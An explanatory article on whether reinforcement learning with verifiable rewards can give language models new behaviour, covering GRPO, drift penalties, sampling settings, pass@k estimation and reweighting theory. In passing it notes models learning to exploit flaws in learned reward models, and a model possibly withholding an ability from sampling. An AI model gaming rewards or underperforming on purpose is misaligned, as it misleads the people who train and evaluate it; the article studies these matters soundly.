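# Can a language model learn new behaviour by reweighting its own samples, or does it need outside data?

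## How a language model learns from its own samples

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions, write code or work through mathematics. Since late 2024, much of this further training has been reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the grade comes from a verifier, an automatic check such as whether the final number matches the known answer or the code passes its tests. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 with the first successful use of RLVR, which the rest of the industry soon adopted.

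Nobody in this loop shows the model a solution. Suppose a model attempts a problem a thousand times and fails every time, so it earns no reward. Its trainer can recognise and reward a correct answer but has no worked solution to give it. Can more training of this kind lead the model to solve the problem, or must a correct solution come from outside, such as from a person or a stronger model?

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of this case. They trained several open models to produce one fixed line from a film, rewarding only outputs that contained it. Quoting a film is very different from writing a proof, but the training loop is the same. Qwen2-7B produced the line in 3.5% of its outputs before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-8B produced it in none of 10,000 samples before training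 and none of 10,000 afterwards.

### The probability of a whole answer

A model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; the software draws one, appends it, and repeats. One complete output, reasoning and final answer together, is a trajectory, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

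$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a trajectory of $T$ tokens, and $\pi$ stands for the model.

A sample's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the sample gets longer. If a model assigns 95% probability to each token of a 200-token solution, it will write exactly that solution about once in 28,500 tries. Its success rate on the problem can still be high, because many differently worded solutions reach the same answer and their probabilities add up. This helps less when every correct solution requires the same unlikely step. If they all have to open with an unusual idea, and the model opens that way once in ten thousand tries, its success rate cannot exceed one in ten thousand, however well it handles the rest.

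### Temperature and top-p

The software usually reshapes the probabilities before it draws a token, and two settings do most of the work. Temperature divides the model's raw token scores $u_i$ by a number $\tau$ before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

At $\tau = 1$ nothing changes. Below 1, likely tokens gain at the expense of unlikely ones.

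*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling. The method keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, and rescales those that remain. The cut was meant to improve quality, because a vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens that are each a poor continuation, and together they are sampled often enough to ruin a text.

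Take a point in a solution where the model considers four tokens:

| Token | Model's own probability | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 0.6, then top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| B | 20% | 10.8% | 11.0% |
| C | 7% | 1.9% | 0 |
| D | 3% | 0.5% | 0 |

The last column uses the sampling settings from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Under these settings, token C never appears, even though the model gives it a probability of one in fourteen. A thousand failures in a row therefore depend on the sampling settings as well as the model, so researchers need a notion of effective support, meaning the trajectories likely enough to appear within a stated number of samples under stated settings.

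### One step of RLVR

The most widely copied version of the RLVR update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Each step begins by sampling answers from the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that R1-Zero, the variant of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at temperature 1, for a total of 512 per step. The verifier then scores each answer. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and a simple pattern match extracts the final answer from the text. The reward is 1 if that answer is 77 and 0 otherwise.

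Next the software compares each score with the others for the same question. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they spread. Finally the software changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine all its probabilities, in the direction that raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. The size of the push is proportional to the advantage, and a clipping rule cuts it off once a probability has moved far enough in the desired direction. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a correct answer contains a blunder that happened to do no harm, the update reinforces the blunder too.

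If one answer in a group of eight is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven wrong ones gets −0.38. With four correct and four wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1. A correct answer is therefore reinforced more strongly when correct answers are rare. Researchers disagree about whether this is desirable, and some drop the division by the standard deviation because it favours questions where nearly all answers are correct or nearly all are wrong. Lambert points out that dropping it gives less weight to hard questions with a single correct answer, which may be just the ones worth learning from.

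If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every difference is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so the formula as written divides zero by zero. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents this, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes. All eight advantages are then exactly zero, and the question contributes nothing to the update. Eight correct answers have the same effect, since each reward equals the mean of 1. *RePO* (2025), a paper on reusing old samples in training, lists this as a notable limitation of GRPO, most evident on tasks that are much too easy or much too hard.

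Trainers plan around this. Lambert reports that many teams sample each candidate problem perhaps 16 times before training starts and keep only those that the model solves 20 to 80% of the time. Such a filter would remove the problem with a thousand failures.

This assumes an outcome reward, which scores only the finished trajectory. A process reward scores the intermediate steps, so eight wrong answers can still get different scores and produce an update. DeepSeek avoided learned scoring models of either kind for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it found that, in long training runs, the model being trained learns to exploit their flaws.

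### The penalty for drifting

A model that chases reward alone may find ways to score well without doing the task, or may lose its fluency. Many recipes therefore charge it for moving away from a reference model. The reference is usually the base model, meaning the model as it stood before the training in question (it may already have gone through some fine-tuning). Up to scaling, Clay and colleagues write the goal as maximising

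$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each output is than under the base model. An output that has become a thousand times as likely contributes about 6.9 each time it is sampled. The penalty is therefore largest for outputs that the base model almost never produced, which are the ones in question here.

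How much the drift penalty holds a model back depends on the coefficient $\beta$. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. R1-Zero used 0.001, which reduces that 6.9 to 0.007, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps in a run of 10,400, so the penalty only measured drift from a recent version of the model. Lambert names several later reasoning models whose developers removed the penalty. So if RLVR cannot produce new behaviour, the drift penalty is unlikely to be the main reason.

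### Training on filtered samples

Filtered self-training, which the literature mostly calls rejection sampling, is a simpler method that doesn't use advantages. The trainer samples a batch of answers from the model, discards those that fail the check, and trains the model on the rest with the same next-token objective used in pretraining. Lambert says trainers usually draw 10 to 30 or more samples per prompt. DeepSeek-R1, unlike R1-Zero, went through such a stage between two rounds of reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts the resulting dataset at about 800,000 samples, including some unrelated to reasoning.

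The filtering methods discard wrong answers and weight all correct answers equally. *DeepSeekMath* compared the variants on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Drawing fresh samples from the model as it improved worked clearly better than drawing them all from the starting model, though the gap appeared only late in training, once the two models had diverged. GRPO did better still. DeepSeek's researchers attribute this to its weights, which vary between answers and can be negative. That is plausible, but GRPO also took its scores from a trained reward model while the filtering methods used a simple correctness check, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

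For the problem with a thousand failures, none of these differences matter. The filter keeps nothing, and there is nothing to train on.

### Training on given solutions

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies a prompt and a finished answer, and the software raises the probability of each token of that answer given the tokens before it. The answer can be one the model would never have written itself. If the model gives the answer a tiny probability, the training error is large.

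Clay and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B, the model that never produced the film quotation, on a mixture of quotations in which a fifth of the examples were the target line. The copy then produced the line in 42.8% of its samples, and training with the same all-or-nothing reward that had no effect on the original raised this to 100%. Since the reward and the model family were the same, the original failed to learn the line because it never sampled it. Memorising a sentence is about the easiest task for fine-tuning, though, so the result is little evidence of how well a model absorbs a difficult proof.

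The given solutions may come from people or from another, usually stronger, model, which is called distillation. Supervised fine-tuning has no verifier, so it trains the model on wrong solutions as readily as right ones. It also tends to be brief, with Lambert giving one or two passes over the data as standard. RLVR can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, with new attempts on each pass.

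*DeepSeekMath* describes these methods in a single framework. Each method adjusts the probabilities of a set of trajectories. The methods differ in where the trajectories come from and how much weight each trajectory gets.

| Method | Source of the trajectories | Weight of each trajectory | If the model never samples a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | People or another model | 1 | Training proceeds as usual |
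| Filtered self-training | The starting model, or the current one | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | No data |
| RLVR with GRPO | The current model | Positive above the group average, negative below | All weights are zero |

### Counting rare successes

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether training has given a model something new, because it barely registers a problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries. The usual alternative is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. If each sample succeeds independently with probability $p$, then pass@k for that problem is

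$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, pass@1 is 0.1% and pass@1000 is about 63%. There is still a 37% chance that all thousand attempts fail, so a thousand failures do not prove that the model cannot succeed.

Pass@k can count lucky answers as successes. In mathematics, a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more samples, so Yue and colleagues checked a subset of the reasoning by hand. A model is much less likely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. Yue and colleagues also concede that with an extremely large $k$, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so a high pass@k is meaningful only when $k$ is small enough to be practical.

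*DeepSeekMath* was an early paper to use pass@K to study this question. After reinforcement learning, the model scored higher when its most common answer out of $K$ was taken as final, but its pass@K did not rise. DeepSeek's researchers tentatively concluded that training had made the model give correct answers it was already producing more often, and had not improved its underlying ability.

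## What it means for a behaviour to lie outside a model's support

DeepSeek concluded that training mostly made the model repeat correct answers it could already give. That conclusion depends on what counts as being able to give an answer. When researchers write that a solution lies outside a base model's support, they may mean any of four things.

| Claim | How to test it | If it is true |
|---|---|---|
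| Every correct trajectory has probability zero | Read the token probabilities and the sampling rules | Sampling under those rules never finds one |
| Correct trajectories are too rare for the budget | Draw more samples | A larger budget may find one |
| The model fails under this prompt or these settings | Change the prompt or the settings | A few different words may be enough |
| The model lacks the ability | No single test settles it | Training has to build the ability |

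Any of these could produce a thousand failures in a row.

### Where true zeros come from

Softmax, the formula that turns token scores into probabilities, divides one exponential by a sum of exponentials. The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so every token gets a positive probability. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same is true of every finite answer that the generation rules allow. For example, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives a positive probability to every proof that fits within its length limit. In this strict sense, neither RLVR nor distillation can add anything to a model's support, because it already contains every allowed answer.

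Sampling rules can reduce a probability to exactly zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of the prompt "My name", after which GPT-2 assigns a probability of 0.96 to "is". Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps the most likely words until their combined probability reaches 0.95, so it keeps only "is" and drops every other word, including "was". Any text that begins "My name was" then has probability zero, however good the rest of it is, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. Finlayson, Koller and Sabharwal (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that a probability threshold can guarantee that every token it keeps could occur in real text, but it also discards some tokens that could occur.

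This matters when training and testing use different settings. Yue and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 in their own training runs, but tested with the narrower settings from the earlier table. Suppose a solution needs that table's token C, which the test settings remove. If training samples without removing any tokens, the base model still chooses token C occasionally. Once training has made token C common enough for the test settings to keep it, the solution looks new in testing, although the base model was already sampling it at the first training step.

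### One trajectory or one answer

In practice, the gap between the probability of one exact solution and the probability of a correct answer is far wider than in the earlier 200-token example. Wu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on five mathematics benchmarks. Its answers averaged 10,422 tokens, and its average uncertainty per token was equivalent to each sampled token having a probability of about 64%. At that rate, the probability of one exact answer of average length is $0.64^{10{,}422}$, or roughly one in $10^{2000}$. Nobody will see this model write the same long solution twice, yet 54.5% of its answers were correct.

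A trained model will always write trajectories that its base model did not produce in a thousand tries, but so will the base model if it is sampled again. Researchers therefore have to group trajectories to compare the models usefully, and they usually group them by final answer because the verifier already checks it. This misses differences in method. If the base model solves a counting problem by listing every case and the trained model finds a short argument, both reach the same number and the comparison shows no change. Grouping by method would catch the difference, but someone has to decide when two methods are the same.

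### Effective support with a cutoff

Wu and colleagues group trajectories by the verifier's verdict. For a model $p$ and a question $x$, they define the success probability of a single sample as

$$s_p(x) = \Pr_{y \sim \tilde{p}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y) = 1\right]$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the model's distribution after temperature and truncation, and $R$ is 1 if the answer passes. For a cutoff $\varepsilon$ above zero, the questions within the model's reach are

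$$A_\varepsilon(p) = \{x : s_p(x) > \varepsilon\}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, a question that the model gets right once in 2,000 tries is outside its effective support, and one that it gets right once in 500 tries is inside. Training that raises the success rate on a question from the first level to the second expands effective support but doesn't change strict support.

This definition counts questions, whereas Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, count trajectories that earn a reward and are likely enough to appear within a fixed number of samples. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, uses the word "effective" in the same practical sense, because no finite number of samples can distinguish a zero probability from a tiny one. Qu admits having no principled way to choose the cutoff, but suggests tying it to the number of samples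 that training will draw.

### How many samples a rare success takes

Nobody can observe $s$ directly. Wu and colleagues draw $n$ samples and count a question as supported if at least one passes, which happens with probability $1-(1-s)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing a success, the number of samples has to be at least

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-s)} \approx \frac{3}{s}$$

For a success rate of one in 10,000, that is 29,956 samples.

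After $n$ failures and no successes, the same calculation run backwards gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate of $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$.

| Samples, all wrong | Highest success rate still plausible | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 1 in 22 |
| 256 | 1.2% | 1 in 86 |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 1 in 342 |
| 8,192 | 0.037% | 1 in 2,735 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

In the film-quotation experiment, Qwen3-8B's 10,000 failures before training leave room for a success rate of up to about one in 3,300.

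Whether a success rate is too low to learn from depends on how many answers the model samples in training, which can be many more than it samples in testing. A training run that samples 16 answers per question on each of 500 passes makes 8,000 attempts at every question. If the success rate stays at one in 10,000, the run has a 55% chance of at least one success on a given question.

Training also draws on many questions at once, and a success on one may help with the others. Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the string by one place and adding three to its first digit (modulo ten), then tested them on problems that chain the two. One version of Gemma-3-1B performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Reinforcement learning still raised its success rate to 47.6%, averaged over three runs. Qu found a likely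 reason in the training logs. Before reinforcement learning, the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If the test problems were equally hard, the model had about a 64% chance of solving none of the 150. Two Qwen models that also scored zero did not improve at all, so the test score did not predict which models would learn.

### Four outcomes of training

Wu and colleagues test what training changed by giving the base and trained models the same questions, settings and number of samples, then sorting the questions by which models solved them.

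| | Trained model succeeds | Trained model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Base model succeeds | Preservation ($P$) | Shrinkage ($S$) |
| Base model fails | Expansion ($E$) | Out of support ($O$) |

Three ratios summarise the table. The retention rate, $P/(P+S)$, is the share of the base model's solved questions that the trained model still solves. The discovery rate, $E/(P+E)$, is the share of the trained model's solved questions that the base model did not solve. The net change, $(E-S)/(P+E+S)$, is the number of questions gained minus the number lost, divided by the number that at least one of the models solves.

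These counts can reveal changes that don't show up in an average. On one 50-question language test, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 12 questions (24%) both before and after RLVR, but only 10 of them were the same questions. Retention was therefore 10/12, or 83%, discovery was 2/12, or 17%, and the net change was zero.

Some of this turnover may be noise. A question with a success rate of exactly one in $n$, tested with $n$ samples, has a 63% chance of being counted as solved. If someone tests the same unchanged model twice, the question will look like expansion about 23% of the time and like shrinkage another 23%. Questions with success rates near one in $n$ can therefore enter or leave the solved set without any training, and two gains against two losses could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues, whose overall counts show more losses than gains, acknowledge that the solved set varies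 between draws when successes are rare.

The category a problem falls into also depends on the sampling budget. On a task about dice, the base model solved none of the problems with 4 samples each, 48% with 1,024 and all of them with 8,192. ProRL, a version of the same model trained with an unusually long RLVR run, solved 82% with 4 samples and all of them with 32. So 82% of the problems count as expansion at 4 samples, but all of them count as preservation at 8,192.

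### Estimating pass@k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave what is now the standard way to estimate pass@k. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. To estimate pass@k for a problem, they draw $n$ samples, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

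The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With one correct answer in 10 samples, the estimated pass@5 is 50%, since a random five of the ten include the correct one half the time. Substituting the observed 10% for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^5$ gives 41%, and this method's estimates are too low on average.

The standard pass@k formula is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, but a single run can still mislead. If none of the $n$ samples is correct, the estimate is zero for every $k$ up to $n$, even when the true value is not. When $k$ equals $n$, each problem scores 1 if any sample is correct and 0 otherwise. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) draws 256 samples and reports pass@k up to $k=256$, so its last point is as noisy as a single draw of 256 samples.

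Temperature also affects the score. Chen and colleagues found that a Codex model with 679 million parameters scored best at temperature 0.2 on pass@1 and at 0.8 on pass@100, where varied answers help because only one has to be right. Comparing models at a single temperature can therefore favour whichever model that temperature suits better.

### Lucky guesses

Lucky guesses inflate pass@k more when there are fewer possible answers. Answers to AIME, an American school mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniformly random guess is right one time in a thousand. The chance that at least one of 1,024 such guesses is right is $1 - 0.999^{1024}$, or about 64%, and with 8,192 guesses it is 99.97%. Real models' wrong answers cluster around plausible values, which can make a lucky hit more or less likely than uniform guessing would, so these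 figures only show how large the problem could get.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with even fewer possible answers. The correct answers to one set of probability problems took only 30 different values, and the starting model solved every problem when given 8,192 samples. Guessing at random among those values would find the right one within 100 tries about 97% of the time.

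They propose a measure called Cover@$\tau$, the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its samples. Suppose one model gets every problem right half the time, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. As $k$ grows, the first model's pass@k climbs towards 100% and the second's stays at 50%. With $\tau$ at 80%, the first scores 0 and the second 50%. Dragoi and colleagues also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of their measure:

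$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, \text{Cover@}\tau \; d\tau$$

At $k = 1024$, 95% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.3%, so pass@1024 almost entirely measures whether a model ever succeeds.

A reliability threshold is too strict for studying new behaviour, though, because it discards rare successes that reinforcement learning might build on. A model that finds a valid derivation once in a thousand attempts, for example, scores zero at any threshold above 0.1%. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping $k$ between 2 and 32, which would also miss most successes this rare. It seems better to keep $k$ large and rule out guesses with the unit tests and hand checks described earlier.

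### Prompts, formats and opening words

A model's success rate depends on the prompt. Yue and colleagues left worked examples out of their prompts to keep the comparison with trained models fair, and found that the base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers. With examples in the prompt, the same models might well have had a different effective support.

A verifier can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. When Wu and colleagues tested a base model on a collection of puzzles, it wrote fractions in typesetting code where the verifier required a slash, put spaces between the letters of palindromes, and answered a factorisation question with "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" where the verifier accepted only the right-hand side. ProRL had trained on these puzzles and mostly used the required format. The researchers clarified the instructions and cleaned up the answers before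 scoring. Otherwise, some of what ProRL had learned about formatting would have looked like new reasoning.

The first words of an answer can matter even more. The probability of a trajectory splits into the probability of its opening $c$ and the probability of the rest given that opening:

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, supplied the opening and let the base model continue. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Olmo-3-7B scored 42% on its own and 78% when its answers had to begin with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay". A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised the score from 72% to 87%. To choose these openings without using correct answers, the researchers listed openings that the model was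 already likely to produce and picked the one after which its sampled answers agreed most.

Wang and colleagues next retrained Olmo from an intermediate checkpoint on a mixture in which "chicken" replaced "okay" throughout. The probability of "Okay" after the full stop and line breaks fell from 15% to about one in two million. At that rate, it would take about six million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Yet when they supplied the word, the model still reasoned and scored 38.3%. Supplying "Chicken" worked almost as well, at 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model retrained on the unedited mixture. Answers beginning with "Okay" had fallen outside any practical effective support, but the model could still reason. Since it could also reason after "Chicken", the experiment shows how rare one route to an ability can become, but does not show a whole ability disappearing from the model's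 samples.

Training can also make good openings rarer by accident. Wei and colleagues trained two base models to follow instructions about matters such as format and length, using a verifier that did not check mathematics. The models' chance of producing at least one correct answer to an AIME problem fell at every sample count from 4 to 32. They also stopped opening with step-by-step work and began to state an answer first. The first token that became dominant after training had an average probability of only 1.9% in one base model and 0.4% in the other. When the researchers controlled the opening, the models' success at solving mathematical problems changed with it, which suggests that training had changed how the models answered more than it had damaged their reasoning. The researchers ran each training configuration only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

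### When the ability may be missing

A better opening doesn't help every model. None of the openings Wang and colleagues tried worked for Llama-3.1-8B. That model may have been trained on too little reasoning of the right kind, or the researchers may not have tried the right words. A model can also withhold an ability, and then even a very large number of samples may not reveal it.

Qu proposes a more direct test, which is to give the model the first few steps of a verified solution and measure how often it completes the rest. If the model fails without help but usually finishes from the third step, it can do the later steps but has difficulty reaching them. Testing each skill separately can mislead. Three of the models in the digit-string experiment had seen the add-three operation only inside longer problems. They scored between 0 and 1% when the prompt asked for that operation alone, yet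 used it correctly in some complete solutions.

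## The argument that reweighting cannot create new behaviour

There is a short mathematical argument that RLVR cannot give a model an ability it lacks. In this argument, training only makes some of the model's existing answers more likely and others less likely, so it cannot add new ones. Part of this is a theorem. The rest depends on treating a neural network as a list of answers, each with its own probability, but networks don't store their answers that way.

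### The best possible reweighting

For such a list, the mathematics is exact. Take a single prompt. The trainer wants the distribution $\pi$ that maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the drift penalty described earlier. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, restate the known solution:

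$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's new probability is its old probability times exp(reward/β), and dividing by $Z$ makes the total come to one. To check that nothing does better, solve the formula for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into the trainer's objective. It simplifies to

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

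The first term is the same for every $\pi$. The second is zero if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

An answer with probability zero therefore stays at zero, whatever the multiplier. Two answers with equal rewards get the same multiplier, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the base model gives correct answer A 1% of the time and correct answer B 0.01% of the time.

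| Answer | Base probability | Multiplier before rescaling | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1% | 22,026 | 98.6% |
| B (correct) | 0.01% | 22,026 | 0.99% |
| All wrong answers | 98.99% | 1 | 0.44% |

When two answers get the same reward, reweighting doesn't change their relative probability. If a brute-force calculation was 100 times as likely as an elegant proof before reweighting, it still is afterwards, so the model will almost always write the calculation.

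Even so, B is now about 99 times as likely as it was, which moves it into effective support if the cutoff is 0.1%. Wu and colleagues prove this more generally. With a right-or-wrong reward, ideal reweighting multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor. That factor is never below one, so pass@k cannot fall at any $k$.

The formula also places almost no limit on how rare a useful answer can be. Correct answers end up with half the total probability if they started at about $e^{-1/\beta}$. That is one in 22,000 for the $\beta$ of 0.1 used here, one in 72 billion for *DeepSeekMath*'s 0.04, and one in $10^{434}$ for R1-Zero's 0.001. Nobody will ever sample an answer as rare as the last of these. The formula can promote it only because it uses every probability in the base model, including those of answers that no one has sampled. In practice the limit comes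 from sampling, which the formula leaves out.

Some developers drop the penalty altogether by setting $\beta$ to zero. Every distribution that puts all its probability on correct answers then earns the same reward, so the objective no longer fixes the ratio of A to B. The ratio depends instead on how the software searches for an optimum.

### What real updates do to the ratio

Suppose each answer on the list has its own adjustable score, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software follows the average gradient of the reward. The score of answer $a$ then moves at a rate proportional to

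$$\pi(a)\,\left(r(a) - \bar{r}\right)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the current average reward. A and B have the same reward, but A is 100 times as likely, so its score climbs 100 times as fast and the ratio between them widens. Luck can widen it further, because an answer that happens to turn up early becomes likelier to turn up again. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a small simulated policy to illustrate rich-get-richer dynamics of this general kind. A drift penalty pulls the ratio back towards its original value, but a weak penalty pulls weakly.

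So ordinary training may make rare correct answers less likely than ideal reweighting would. This fits the results of Wu and colleagues, who compared a later version of ProRL with its base model on 3,404 questions and found that it had gained correct answers to 48 and lost them on 175. Sampling noise alone would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, and ideal reweighting would produce no real losses. Their proof assumes sampling without truncation, so the narrower test settings may account for some of the losses. But anyone who uses the reweighting formula to explain why a trained model stays close to its base still has to explain the other losses, which the formula doesn't predict.

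### Answers missing from the stored samples

The ideal distribution is easy to approximate if good samples are available. Shu and colleagues draw a fixed set of answers from the base model and score them. They then weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, estimating $Z$ from the same samples, and fine-tune on the weighted set. With unlimited samples, this method has the same target as RLVR with a drift penalty.

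With a finite set, the weights can only move probability among the stored answers. Let $S$ be the stored set and $\pi^*(S)$ the total probability that the ideal distribution gives to it. Shu and colleagues prove that the best distribution confined to $S$ is $\pi^*$ cut down to $S$ and rescaled, and that it falls short of the optimum by

$$\beta \log \frac{1}{\pi^*(S)}$$

In the example, if the samples contain neither A nor B, then $\pi^*(S)$ is at most 0.44% and the shortfall is at least 0.54. The optimum has a value of 0.54, so the whole gain is lost. Further passes over the same data don't help, and neither does a smaller $\beta$, which only amplifies the differences between answers already in the set. If every stored answer is wrong, there are no differences to amplify, so each answer gets a weight of exactly 1 and the model trains on its own mistakes.

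If the samples contain A but not B, the shortfall is only about 0.001, so this objective gives a trainer very little reason to look for a new method on a problem the model can already solve.

For problems that the base model often solves, a fixed set of samples may be enough for training. Shu and colleagues compared their method with GRPO, which keeps drawing new samples, in single runs with Qwen3-8B.

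| | Base model | Weighted stored samples | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 87.7% | 90.7% | 90.0% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 55.8% | 62.0% | 61.4% |
| Training time on GSM8K | – | 6.8 hours | 45.4 hours |

The two methods differ too little to be ranked from single runs. Still, most of what GRPO achieved here did not require new samples.

### The argument in four steps

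The case against new behaviour extends these results from a list of answers to a trained model:

1. Training rewards only answers that the model samples.
2. An update changes the probabilities of those answers and no others.
3. Later rounds of sampling add nothing that earlier rounds lacked.
4. So the trained model stays within the base model's support.

The first step is true of RLVR by design. If someone adds a worked solution from elsewhere, the method is no longer pure RLVR. However, the samples come from the current model, which may be very different from the base model by the thousandth update.

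### Rewarding one answer changes others

The second step is nearly right for a list of probabilities. If the software raises one entry, it has to shrink the others to keep the total at one, but the entries are otherwise independent.

Even within a single prompt, training can make an answer more likely without ever sampling it. A language model writes answers token by token, so answers with the same opening share that opening's probability. Suppose A and B both begin with an unusual first step that the model takes 1% of the time. After that step, it continues to A 99% of the time and to B 1% of the time, which gives roughly the base probabilities in the table. Training now samples and rewards A, but never B. Say this raises the probability of the first step to 50% and halves B's share of the continuations to 0.5%. B's overall probability is then $0.5 \times 0.005$, or one in 400, up from one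 in 10,000. B is now 25 times as likely as before, although it has become less likely relative to A.

Shared weights extend the effect to other prompts. The same weights produce every answer to every question, so an update that reinforces answer $y$ also shifts the probability of some other answer $y'$, which may belong to a different question. For a small step of size $\eta$, the shift is approximately

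$$\Delta \log \pi(y') \approx \eta\, A(y)\; \nabla \log \pi(y) \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y')$$

Here $A(y)$ is the advantage of the sampled answer. Each gradient $\nabla$ lists how strongly every weight affects the log-probability of one answer, and the dot product measures how much the two lists agree. Reinforcing one answer makes the other more likely if both depend on the same weights in the same way, and less likely if they depend on them in opposite ways.

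The clearest evidence for this is that training improves benchmark scores. If the model were a list with a separate entry for each prompt, practice on one set of problems would not help with another. The theorem about stored samples covers only prompts that have them, but Shu and colleagues' model improved on test questions, which had none. The effect also extends beyond mathematics. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic conversations to train traits such as honesty and openness to correction, and found evidence that such training can improve a model's behaviour more broadly.

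Side effects can also be harmful. In the instruction-following experiment described earlier, training that included no mathematics made the models less likely to solve AIME problems. The same mechanism could explain why ProRL lost the ability to solve so many questions, but Wu and colleagues compared complete training recipes, so they could not tell which part caused the losses.

This shows that training can change behaviour that was never sampled during training. It doesn't prove that training can produce behaviour the base model practically never showed, because an honest answer that didn't come up in training may still be one the base model often gave.

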